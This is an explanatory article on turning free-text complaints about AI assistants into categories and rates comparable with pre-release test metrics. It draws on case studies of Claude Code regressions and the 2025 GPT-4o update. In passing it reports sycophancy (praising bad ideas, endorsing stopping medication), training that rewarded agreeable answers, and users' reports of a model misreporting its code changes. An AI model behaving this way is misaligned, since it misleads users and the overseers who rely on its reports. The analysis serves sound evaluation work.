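# Classifying free-text complaints about AI models into categories comparable with pre-release tests

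## Complaints, release tests and the rates each produces

AI developers learn how their models fail mainly from tests before release and user complaints afterward. Many of the tests produce a percentage, such as the share of answers that contain a fabricated fact. Some users complain by writing to customer support, filling in a feedback form or posting a screenshot with a caption. These complaints are free text in the user's own words, and they have no category until someone assigns one.

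Developers have good reason to compare complaints with test results. If complaints about invented facts rise after a release that did well on its fabrication test, the test may have missed something, or more people may have used the product that week. The developer can't tell which from the complaints alone. To find out, the developer has to turn them into a rate that is similar enough to the test's rate to compare.

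In an invented example with round numbers, a company releases a new version of its AI assistant. Over the next week, users hold 10 million conversations with it and send the company 10,000 free-text complaints. Some are about made-up facts, such as a court case that never took place or a book nobody wrote. The new version had passed the company's test for made-up facts before release, and the company wants to know whether the complaints are consistent with that result.

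### How a release test becomes a number

A release gate is a set of tests whose results can stop a model or an update from being released, and many tests are not part of one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, lists the checks it ran on new models at the time: offline evaluations (fixed sets of questions, without real users), hands-on sessions by in-house experts, safety evaluations, and A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users to see how they reacted. The safety evaluations could block a launch, while tests for hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact) were used more to track progress. OpenAI then committed to treating hallucination as grounds for blocking a launch too, so a test can become part of the gate without any change to its questions.

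Developers can also require a model to pass tests before they use it widely themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model, describes "blocking alignment evaluations" that the company introduced as a check before its staff could use Astra models widely as coding agents.

A gate metric is one number that a release gate produces. In the example, the company's testers might collect 2,000 prompts that tend to draw out factual claims and have the new version answer each of them. A grader, which can be a person or a second language model, then compares every answer with a written definition of the failure, such as presenting a nonexistent person, event, source or quotation as real. If the grader marks 60 answers as failures, the metric is 60 out of 2,000, or 3%. The company had set its threshold at 4% in advance, so the version passes.

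That 3% depends heavily on which prompts the testers chose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a factuality test built from ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. The new model answers in those same conversations, and OpenAI calculates how often the new answer contains any error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. The test deliberately uses hard cases, and when OpenAI ran it again for Astra, it warned that the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use and should not be read as rates for ordinary use. Similarly, the invented company's 3% describes 2,000 prompts that its testers picked because they invite factual claims, and the share among 10 million everyday conversations could be far lower.

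### What users send after a release

After a release, a developer receives roughly three kinds of text. For comparison with a test, the main difference between them is whether the conversation is attached.

A support ticket typically includes an account, a date and an exchange with a support agent, so the company can at least ask the user what happened. Many tickets are about things other than the model's answers, such as billing or passwords. The conversation with the assistant is usually missing unless the user pasted some of it in.

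Feedback forms and public posts tend to be shorter. A form inside the product can record the model version and link to the conversation, if the company built it that way and the user agrees to share. An app-store review or forum thread has only its text and perhaps a cropped screenshot. The developer generally cannot trace the post to an account, and often cannot tell which model version the person was using.

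Flagged conversations, which a user or an automatic filter has marked as a problem, have the opposite strengths. They include the prompt and the answer, so a grader can read both and check the facts, but they often lack the user's explanation of what was wrong. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it doesn't show whether the user objected to a false date, a refusal or the tone. If a filter flagged the conversation, the user may not have objected to anything.

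The most useful record is a written comment attached to the conversation it is about, because an analyst who has only the comment cannot check the user's account.

### What a labeler does

A labeler is the person or language model that assigns categories to complaints. It works from a category scheme, a list of categories with rules for assigning a record to each. Graders do similar work on the model's answers.

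Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, printed a complete example of a classification prompt. Their categories are for finding product ideas in app-store reviews, but the same method can be applied to complaints about AI assistants. The prompt first tells the model to reply only with a number from 0 to 8, or with several numbers separated by semicolons if the review touches several categories. It then lists the nine categories, each with a line of explanation, and ends with the review. A longer version adds sample reviews with the expected answers. The table paraphrases one sample for each category.

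| Number | Category | A review that belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opinion with no specific report | The user loves the game |
| 1 | Bugs, errors, bad quality | The user cannot get into the app |
| 2 | How the app makes money | Canceling the subscription is hard to find |
| 3 | Suggestions for features or content | A request for home-screen widgets |
| 4 | Customer support | Nobody in support replies |
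| 5 | Performance | Half the battery is gone by morning |
| 6 | Security and privacy | The company sells users' private data |
| 7 | Ethical concerns | The app censors selectively |
| 8 | Open requests for help | How does one change the language? |

A program pastes one review into the prompt, sends it to the language model and reads the category numbers in the reply. In one worked example, the reviewer asks whether a prize winner can stay anonymous, worries that the company holds their name and address, and adds that an email about it got no reply. The expected answer is "4;6", for customer support and security. If a reply contains no valid number, the program fills in a fallback category so that the reply counts against the model.

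Some of the samples could fit more than one category. In one, a phone becomes extremely hot and then the game crashes. The expected answer is 1, although the heat alone might suggest 5. A review that calls an app a scam goes under 6, but another reader might have picked 2 or 7. Two people who independently coded the same 1,000 reviews also disagreed on some of them. Nowak and colleagues report an observed agreement of 0.89. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.77.

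This scheme would be nearly useless for the invented company because a complaint that the assistant made up a court case would go under 1, together with every crash and failed login. The company needs its own scheme with a category for made-up facts and a rule for what belongs in it.

### Scoring the labeler

Suppose the company writes that scheme and has a language model label all 10,000 complaints, and that careful human readers could determine the correct label for each one. If 1,000 of the complaints really are about made-up facts, the result might look like this.

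| | Really about made-up facts | Really about something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler chose "made-up facts" | 800 | 450 | 1,250 |
| Labeler chose another category | 200 | 8,550 | 8,750 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the labeler finds, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Specificity is the share of records outside the category that the labeler correctly leaves out, here 8,550 of 9,000, or 95%. Precision is the share of records the labeler put in the category that belong there, here 800 of 1,250, or 64%.

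Specificity can be 95% while precision is only 64% because a 5% error rate on 9,000 unrelated complaints produces 450 false alarms, compared with 800 correct finds. Precision also depends on how common the category is. If only 100 of the 10,000 complaints were about made-up facts, a labeler with the same recall and specificity would find 80 of them and add 495 false alarms, so precision would drop to about 14%.

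Graders make the same kinds of mistake. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI tracks a category called fabricated facts and cautions that the model judging it has lower precision, so more of the answers it marks are false alarms.

Many papers combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which reaches 1 only when both are perfect. On the app reviews, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on labeled examples scored 0.95 for plain opinions (475 in the test set), 0.87 for bugs (240) and 0.47 for ethical concerns (19). With only 19 ethical concerns, a few different answers would have changed that score noticeably, and a developer looking for a rare kind of complaint should expect the same problem.

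### From a count to a rate

The labeler's figure of 1,250 is a count. A rate also needs a denominator and a time window, and the choice of denominator changes what the rate measures. The count is equivalent to 12.5% of all complaints, or 12.5 per 100,000 conversations (0.0125%) in the first week. The gate metric was 3% of test answers. A slide titled "fabricated facts" could show any of these three rates, and they don't contradict each other because each has a different denominator.

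The share of complaints is the easiest of these rates to misread, because it also depends on how many people complain about other problems. If a billing fault brings in another 10,000 complaints in the same week, the share about made-up facts falls by half, to 6.25%, even though the assistant invents as many court cases as before.

Test results have the same ambiguity. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing GPT-5 models with older ones, shows two error rates for each model. For gpt-5-main, 9.6% of individual claims were incorrect, and 11.6% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the older GPT-4o, the rates were 12.9% and 20.6%. The newer model's error rate was therefore about a quarter lower when counted by claim and 44% lower when counted by response.

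*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports a real rate and defines each part of it. The researchers had a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, and used a grader with a fixed prompt to look for fabricated facts. They later ran the same grader on real traffic. The numerator was the number of assistant turns (single replies by the model) that the grader marked. The denominator was all the turns they sampled between day 7 and day 21 after release, from users who let OpenAI use their data for improving models. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 127.2 marked turns per 100,000 and observed 322.3, about two and a half times as many. Assuming no change from the previous model's rate of 267.7 would have been more accurate. Because the grader prompt and the unit were the same for the forecast and the observation,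 the error cannot come from a change in the definition or the denominator.

If the invented assistant fabricated facts as often as the grader found in GPT-5.4, and every conversation had only one reply, the week would have contained about 32,000 fabrications. The company received only 10,000 complaints on all subjects, so the complaint rate would depend as much on the reporting propensity (the probability that a user who meets a failure complains about it) as on the model's behavior.

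To compare the 10,000 texts with the 3%, the company's analysts have to work out what each complaint implies about the model's behavior and check that their complaint category covers the same failure as the gate metric. They grade severity, merge duplicate reports, and group related conversations without exposing the people in them. Then they measure the labeler's errors, adjust the complaint count for those errors, and divide the result by a suitable measure of use.

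## What a complaint says about the model's behavior

A gate metric counts something the model did. Users write about that, but also about how the product felt, why they think it went wrong and what they would like instead, often all in one complaint. Suppose the invented company receives this: "I can't trust it anymore. It gave me a court case that doesn't exist, obviously because you moved us to a cheaper model. Just tell me when you don't know."

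The lost trust is a symptom, meaning something the user experienced. Inventing the court case is a behavior, something the model did that another person could find in the conversation. The cheaper model is a cause, an explanation for the behavior. The last sentence is a preference about how the assistant should act.

The user is the best authority on the symptom and the preference. The company needs the conversation to confirm the behavior, and its own logs, code and experiments to confirm the cause. The user has never seen those internal records, so the user's claim about a cheaper model is a guess even if it turns out to be right. Only the invented court case belongs in a rate that the company compares with its 3%.

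### "It got dumber" and "it forgot what I said"

"It got dumber" describes a symptom, not a specific behavior that a labeler could look for in a conversation. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*, a 2025 news report, quotes a Reddit user who wrote that Anthropic's model Claude had become "significantly dumber" and had "ignored its own plan and messed up the code." A labeler with the conversation could check whether the code followed the plan. Other users said Claude had started to "lie about the changes it made to code." The behavior they describe is giving a false account of the changes, and the word "lie" adds a theory about intent.

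The word "got" is also awkward because the user is reporting a change, usually by comparing today's answers with a memory. In 2023, according to The Decoder, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 dumber. OpenAI denied making major changes, and many people decided that the novelty had worn off. In August 2024, Anthropic investigated complaints that Claude had become less helpful. It initially found no widespread problem and confirmed that it had not changed the model, according to a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reposted on his blog. In 2025 and 2026, very similar complaints turned out to have technical faults behind them, so the wording alone doesn't separate these cases from the earlier ones.

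"It forgot what I said" combines a behavior with an explanation. The behavior, which a labeler can check, is that the model acted against an instruction the user gave earlier in the conversation. The explanation is that the instruction was lost, but the model may have had it and failed to follow it. The app may also have cut the instruction to save space, or the user may have given it in another conversation that the assistant couldn't see. If the conversation shows the behavior, a careful labeler records it without attributing it to memory.

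### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program in which Claude reads, writes and runs code in a user's project. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had gotten worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) summarized the complaint as Claude suddenly feeling bad, which describes a symptom but not its cause. On April 23, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

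| Change | In effect (2026) | Effect that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent |
| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Coding quality fell |

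Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Some users had complained that on the high setting it thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort on most tasks, so the company made medium the default. Other users then complained that the product felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. The company reversed the change after users said they would rather start with more intelligence and lower the effort for simple tasks. Both groups were complaining about the same tradeoff, so what looks like a report of a defect also reflects a preference between speed and intelligence.

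The second change contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of that session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

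The third change was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, when only the effort change was in effect, and at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Each change reached a different set of users on a different schedule. Someone who had raised the effort setting and never left a session idle could have used the product throughout March without encountering either of the first two problems. Between April 11 and April 15, none of the three changes was in effect, so a user who complained on April 13 was describing an earlier session, an installation without the fix, or something the postmortem doesn't cover.

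Anthropic's staff did not reproduce the problems at first. Many of them were using a different build from the public one. The deletion bug appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. The bug had already passed human and automated code review and several kinds of automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find its origin.

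Anthropic tested the instruction to write less internally for several weeks and saw no drop on the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time to see what each did. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) calls this a 3% drop in quality, which slightly overstates the result of a single test that Anthropic doesn't name. The result still shows that a release can pass every test a company runs and fail one that it left out.

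A category called "less intelligent" would have included complaints caused by all three changes. The deletion bug alone would have caused complaints under "forgetful", "repetitive" and, if Anthropic is right, "usage limits".

### "My limit ran out in an hour"

Claude subscribers get a usage allowance for each five-hour session. MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug [Update]* (2026) dates the first complaints about the allowance to March 23. Several subscribers said they had used it up in an hour or two with work that had never caused trouble before, and one saw usage jump from 21% to 100% on a single prompt.

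Anthropic's explanation changed over the following month. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar announced that the company had deliberately made session limits run out faster at peak hours on weekdays, and that about 7% of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before. Another employee, Lydia Hallie, later named the peak-hour limits and users' growing conversations as the two main reasons for the usage drain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*. Hallie said Anthropic had also fixed some bugs, but that none had led to incorrect billing.

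In its April postmortem, Anthropic added that it believes the deletion bug drove the separate reports of limits draining too fast. Anthropic stores input it has already processed so that the next request in a session costs less. The bug kept changing the input, so it no longer matched the stored copy and the system had to reprocess more of the conversation. This may well have caused many of the reports, but the bug shipped on March 26 and can't account for the complaints of the three days before.

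None of these explanations requires the model to have given a bad answer. A labeler who has only the sentence "my limit ran out in an hour" should record the symptom and leave the behavior blank. If the conversation shows the model rewriting the same file nine times, the labeler should record that behavior too.

### What a transcript adds

The most detailed complaint of that spring combined a measured behavior, a proposed cause and a symptom. It came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that she found Claude had moved from reading several files before making a change to editing almost straight away. Laurenzo linked this to shallower reasoning and concluded that Claude could not be trusted with complex engineering.

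Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, disputed the cause. He said a change to the interface had hidden the reasoning without reducing it, so the saved files no longer contained the text Laurenzo was trying to measure. He also listed two changes that would have affected how much the model reasoned, including the lower default effort. The finding about edits is based on the record of tool calls, so it holds whoever is right about the reasoning.

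In the same discussion, Cherny asked a user who reported rushed work to submit the session through the product's bug command, to see whether the cause was a fault or ordinary variance. Another user posted the codes for several sessions. After reading five transcripts, Cherny reported that every request had been sent at high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. In some turns the model had made things up, including a software version number and a list of packages. It had produced no reasoning in those turns, and the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected a feature that lets the model decide how much to think, and suggested turning it off. One person in the thread said this made a huge difference, while another kept getting poor results.

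Those made-up details are what matters for the invented company. They count as fabrications whether or not Cherny's suspicion was right, and without the transcripts they would have gone unnoticed in a general complaint about quality.

### The bugs of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar case from the summer before, when three faults in the systems that run Claude overlapped and at first looked like normal variation in feedback.

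One fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages tended to go there too. So some users had a bad week while others noticed nothing. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third disrupted how the model picked its next word.

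Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not detect the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the finished work can then record a success even if a user watching the work would see the mistake. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect rising complaints with recent changes. When negative reports jumped on August 29, the day of a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers, it did not immediately connect the two.

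Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers can open users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. When someone posted on Reddit that Claude had gotten worse, the engineers learned of a symptom but had no conversation to examine. The restriction is a good one, and privacy-preserving clustering, which groups conversations without showing them to staff, can reduce the difficulty it causes. But an engineer trying to reproduce a bug usually needs the actual prompt.

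A complaint about stray Thai characters is much more useful than a complaint that the model is "worse", because the characters are visible in the answer and a program can search for them. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its process for deploying changes.

### Asking users for more

A better form can collect some of the missing information. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, described in *MonitrLLM*, that asks for a description of the interaction with ChatGPT, its purpose, how it went, a link to the conversation and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. In a two-week trial, 26 college students submitted 206 reports, and the researchers could retrieve the conversation for 194 of them.

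Two of the researchers coded every conversation independently and then settled their disagreements. They read the student's purpose and notes before the transcript, and counted a conversation as a failure only if the notes or the rating indicated that the student hadn't gotten what they wanted. By that standard, 45 of the 194 conversations failed.

| Failure category | What it covers | Conversations | Mean rating |
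|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation and reframing | The model answers a different question from the one intended | 15 | 2.80 |
| Dissatisfaction unspecified | The user is unhappy and the coders can't tell why | 11 | 3.18 |
| Friction and nonconvergence | Repeated attempts produce nothing usable | 10 | 2.60 |
| Factual error or hallucination | Incorrect claims or invented details | 7 | 3.57 |
| Refusal or capability limit | The model declines or is unable to do the task | 1 | 4.00 |
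| Missing grounding or citation | The user asks for sources and gets inadequate ones | 1 | 4.00 |

Conversations without a failure had a mean rating of 4.54, compared with 3.02 for those with one. Part of that gap exists because a low rating was one reason a conversation could be counted as a failure. The 45 failures aren't an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails, because the students chose which conversations to report and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on.

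The misinterpretation and factual error categories describe the model's behavior. Nonconvergence is closer to a symptom, because it means the exchange made no progress, which many different behaviors could cause.

The 11 unexplained cases are almost a quarter of the failures, even though the coders had the transcript, the purpose and the student's notes for each one. One student wrote that the output "still sounded very AI," which is a clear enough preference but doesn't identify a particular mistake.

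The factual errors suggest that complaint counts can understate how often a model makes up facts. The conversations with these errors had a fairly high mean rating, and Ojewale and colleagues suspect that students often noticed only some of the errors, so they treat their count of seven as a lower bound. In one long conversation, the student gave a rating of 4 and called the exchange helpful, but mentioned in the notes that about 10% of it was inaccurate. The transcript looked like a success, and a company that collected only ratings would have counted the student as satisfied.

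### Behavior first, cause separately

The company in the example should therefore label the behavior in each complaint where the evidence supports a label, and record the cause in a separate field that it can leave empty. One reason is that the gate metric's grader marks an answer containing an invented court case regardless of whether a bug, a setting or the training produced it. The complaint category has to work the same way for the two rates to be comparable.

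Explanations of a problem's cause also get revised. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) recounts how the company first implied that nothing was wrong, then presented some of the changes as being for users' benefit, and finally admitted three missteps. Analysts who had sorted complaints by cause in early April would have had to sort them again at the end of the month, relying on the explanations of a company with an interest in the answer. Relying on users' theories would have been no safer, since many suspected Anthropic of making the model worse to save computing power, which the company denies. Recording such theories in a separate field keeps them out of the counts but preserves them in case one proves right.

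To fix "acted against an earlier instruction", engineers need to know which part of the system failed, but the complaint rarely contains that information. Facts that the product can attach automatically are more useful, such as the date, the model version, the effort setting and how long the session sat idle. With those fields, a cluster of "forgetful" complaints from sessions resumed after an hour would have pointed engineers toward the deletion bug fairly quickly.

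This approach will leave many complaints without a behavior label. A user who names the nonexistent court case has reported a behavior, and the company can look the case up, though without the conversation it can't tell whether the user had asked for a fictional one. A user who writes only "I can't trust it anymore" has reported a symptom. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 complaints are like that, and the labeler has left all of them out of the 1,250 it marked as made-up facts. Anywhere from none to all of those 500 users may have met a fabrication. Even before any correction for labeling errors, the rate could be anywhere from 12.5 to 17.5 complaints per 100,000 conversations, and rereading the 500 texts won't narrow that range.

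## When a complaint category and a test measure the same thing

The invented company has 1,250 complaints that its labeler filed under "made-up facts" and a gate metric called "fabricated facts". The names are so similar that someone will probably put both numbers on one chart. The company should first check that both are based on the same definition of the failure, unit of counting, product, model version, and rule for borderline cases.

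### What has to match

The gate's grader fails an answer only if it presents something nonexistent as real. Users apply "made up" more loosely. If the assistant gives the wrong opening hours for a real restaurant, a user may well write that it "made up the hours", and the labeler will probably file the complaint under "made-up facts". The grader would pass the same answer because the restaurant exists. Complaints in this category can therefore rise while the failure rate at the gate stays flat.

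Small differences in how a category is worded can greatly reduce agreement between raters. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had a language model grade math solutions for one error, in which the solver notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers of the languages involved judged the same solutions, but their instructions gave a narrower definition and an example. On 106 solutions, Cohen's kappa between the model and one group of speakers was only 0.147. When Beesetty gave the same model the speakers' instructions word for word, kappa rose to 0.636. Two groups of speakers had reached 0.659 with each other on a slightly larger set, so the difference in instructions explained most of the disagreement.

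A complaint category and a test can define a failure identically but count it in different units. The pre-release metric is a share of answers, while a complaint may cover a whole conversation or a month of use. If 3% of answers contained a fabrication and the failures were independent, about 26% of ten-answer conversations would contain at least one. A fault can also affect a larger share of users than of requests, as Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 did in Claude Code.

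The released product may also differ from the model that was tested. Suppose the company ran its pre-release tests on the model alone, but the released assistant can search the web. A user complains about an invented court case, which the assistant copied from a satirical website. The complaint is accurate, but the tests could not have caught the problem because the tested model had no web access. A release can also take days to reach everyone, so some of the first week's complaints will be about the old version of the model.

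Borderline cases can change a count substantially, as US death statistics show. In 1999, the United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's scheme for coding causes of death. Some death certificates mention a vehicle accident on a road without saying that the vehicle had a motor. Coders using ICD-9 assumed that it did, while ICD-10 required the certificate to be explicit. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, classified the same deaths under both revisions and found 17,051 motor vehicle deaths under ICD-9 but only 14,539 under ICD-10, a drop of 15%. US officials then decided to count accidents on a highway or road as motor vehicle accidents after all, which reduced the drop to about 2.5%.

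The company has many borderline cases of its own, such as a real book credited to the wrong author. It can count these cases or exclude them, as long as the labeler and the grader follow the same rule.

### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one scheme to those of another. For an AI assistant, part of one might look like this.

| Complaint category | Gate metric | Relation |
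|---|---|---|
| Refused a harmless request | Share of harmless prompts refused | One-to-one |
| Ignored my instructions | Format errors; instructions dropped after several turns | One-to-many |
| Made-up facts; bad links and sources | Fabricated facts | Many-to-one |
| My usage limit ran out | None | No counterpart among the tests |
| None | Help with building a weapon | No counterpart among the complaints |

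The company can compare a complaint category directly with a test only if their row is one-to-one and the definition, unit, version and borderline rule also match. With a one-to-many row, it knows how many users felt ignored but can't divide them between the two tests without rereading the complaints. With a many-to-one row, it can combine the complaint categories if it counts each complaint filed under both only once.

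The ICD revisions contain the same relations. ICD-9 had one code for a heart attack and ICD-10 has six, so a statistician can compare the total of the six with the old code. Essential hypertension went from three codes to one, so nobody can recover the old detail from the new code alone.

Some categories appear only in complaints or only in tests, and they are easy to overlook because there is no second number to compare. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) classifies the problems that users report with language models, including usage limits and service disruption, which no test of a model's answers would measure. Tests can also cover problems that users don't report. In 2025, the safety evaluations that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. Someone who gets the dangerous instructions they asked for has no reason to complain, so a lack of complaints about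 such answers is not evidence that the model is safe.

### Starting from the tests or from the complaints

The company can base its complaint categories on the test suite, making one category for each gate metric and giving the labeler the grader's written definition. This sets the definitions before anyone reads a complaint and keeps the categories the same from one release to the next. The method suits a company that mainly wants to know whether its existing tests predict the problems users run into, but every complaint about something the company didn't test ends up in the nearest wrong category or in none.

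Building upward means deriving the categories from the complaints. Gan, Held and Yang (2026) did this for voice assistants in *Putting HUMANS first*. They had 776 people each talk to one of seven models for up to ten minutes, rate it and explain their ratings. Of the 741 who left feedback, 621 expressed some dissatisfaction or suggested an improvement. A language model summarized each of these complaints, proposed 25 categories from all 621 summaries in one prompt, and then assigned each complaint to one or more categories.

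The largest category was a robotic or unnatural speaking style, with 266 complaints, while incorrect or unreliable information had 29. A scheme copied from a test of factual accuracy would have had no category for the most common complaint, which is the best argument for building categories from the complaints themselves. The count of 266 may be somewhat inflated, though, because participants wrote their explanations just after rating the assistant on naturalness.

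Categories that a model derives from the complaints are harder to compare with tests. It isn't obvious which test would match "insufficient proactivity" or "unhelpful response strategy", two of the 25 categories. Running the model on next month's complaints may also produce a different list, so the company would have to keep the categories fixed to follow a trend.

A hybrid scheme is probably best for the company. It would take its main categories from the pre-release gate, add a few for common complaints that no test covers, and include a "none of these" class for other behavior. Complaints that describe only a symptom, like "I can't trust it anymore", need a separate class, because mixing them with clearly described new failures would make those failures harder to spot. Ojewale and colleagues had a similar case in their student reports, where one participant called a brainstorming answer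 "really generic" but added that this was inevitable and even preferable.

The "none of these" class is useful only if someone monitors it. Suppose it normally holds 8% of complaints and rises to 14%, or 1,400 complaints, in the week after the release. An analyst reads 100 of them at random and finds that 40 are about the assistant praising terrible ideas. That suggests there are roughly 560 such complaints in the class, enough to justify a new category and a new test.

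The company should then run the labeler with the new category on older complaints too, because a new category can include complaints that were previously filed under similar ones. ICD-10 added a code for certain obstructive lung diseases that ICD-9 had split among bronchitis, emphysema and asthma. When Anderson and colleagues coded the same deaths under both revisions, the number filed under bronchitis fell from 2,320 to 913, which could be mistaken for a large drop in bronchitis deaths.

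### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users, a complaint with no matching pre-release test. OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of the model's behavior, generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

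OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B tests were a poor substitute for the missing test. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favor agreeable answers. If training had pushed the model toward answers that get a thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs-ups would tend to make the update look like an improvement.

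Users then reported behavior that clearly went beyond tone. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT praised an absurd business idea and endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. Another user said that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT began insisting they were a divine messenger. A labeler restricted to categories from the existing tests could have split these reports among tone, medical advice and "other", and each group might have looked too small to worry about.

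OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was clear from its monitoring, which included user feedback. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. A labeler who knows only that a complaint was sent on Monday therefore can't tell whether it is about the update, the update with the new system prompt, or the older version that OpenAI was restoring.

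OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account, it said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. For some releases, it planned an optional early testing phase.

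These changes fill the empty cell in OpenAI's crosswalk, but outsiders can't check how well. Georgetown Law wrote that, as of July 30, 2025, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Any test written after the complaints arrive also has no earlier results, so the developer has to run it on the old versions to learn whether the new one is better.

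Even with a matching test, complaints may be a weak measure of sycophancy. Only 14 of the 621 complaints that Gan and colleagues collected were about an assistant being over-agreeable. Perhaps the assistants rarely flattered anyone, but people who enjoy being agreed with also have little reason to complain.

### Complaints with several labels

One complaint can describe several failures. Suppose a user writes that the assistant invented a court case and then refused to correct itself. If the labeler can choose only one category, it might choose the refusal, and the complaint would not be counted as a fabrication, even though the pre-release test's grader would have marked one.

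In Beesetty's math study, 50.1% of 1,546 failed solutions had evidence of more than one kind of error. The program gave each failure a single label by checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Beesetty tried all six orders that could make a difference, using the same solutions and evidence each time, and the share of failures assigned to the noticed-then-dropped error ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. The share with any evidence of that error was 76.4% in every order, so a company can compare that kind of figure with a gate metric.

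Allowing several labels solves this problem but risks double counting. Gan and colleagues' 25 categories contain 1,536 labels for 621 complaints, about two and a half per complaint. Three of the categories concern the quality of the conversation.

| What Gan and colleagues counted | Number | Share of 621 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic or unnatural speaking style | 266 | 42.8% |
| Stilted conversation flow | 117 | 18.8% |
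| Overly verbose responses | 107 | 17.2% |
| Mentions of the three, added together | 490 | Not a share of complaints |
| Distinct complaints with at least one of the three | 352 | 56.7% |

The sum is larger than the number of complaints because someone who found the assistant both robotic and long-winded is counted twice. Gan and colleagues give the correct share, 56.7%, but later write that such issues drive 78.9% of dissatisfaction. That figure is 490 divided by 621, which counts each mention as a separate complaint.

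"Drive" is also too strong for either number. A user can mention a robotic voice but be unhappy mainly because the assistant failed to book a flight. In the same study, naturalness ratings correlated less strongly with overall satisfaction (0.63) than task effectiveness ratings did (0.78).

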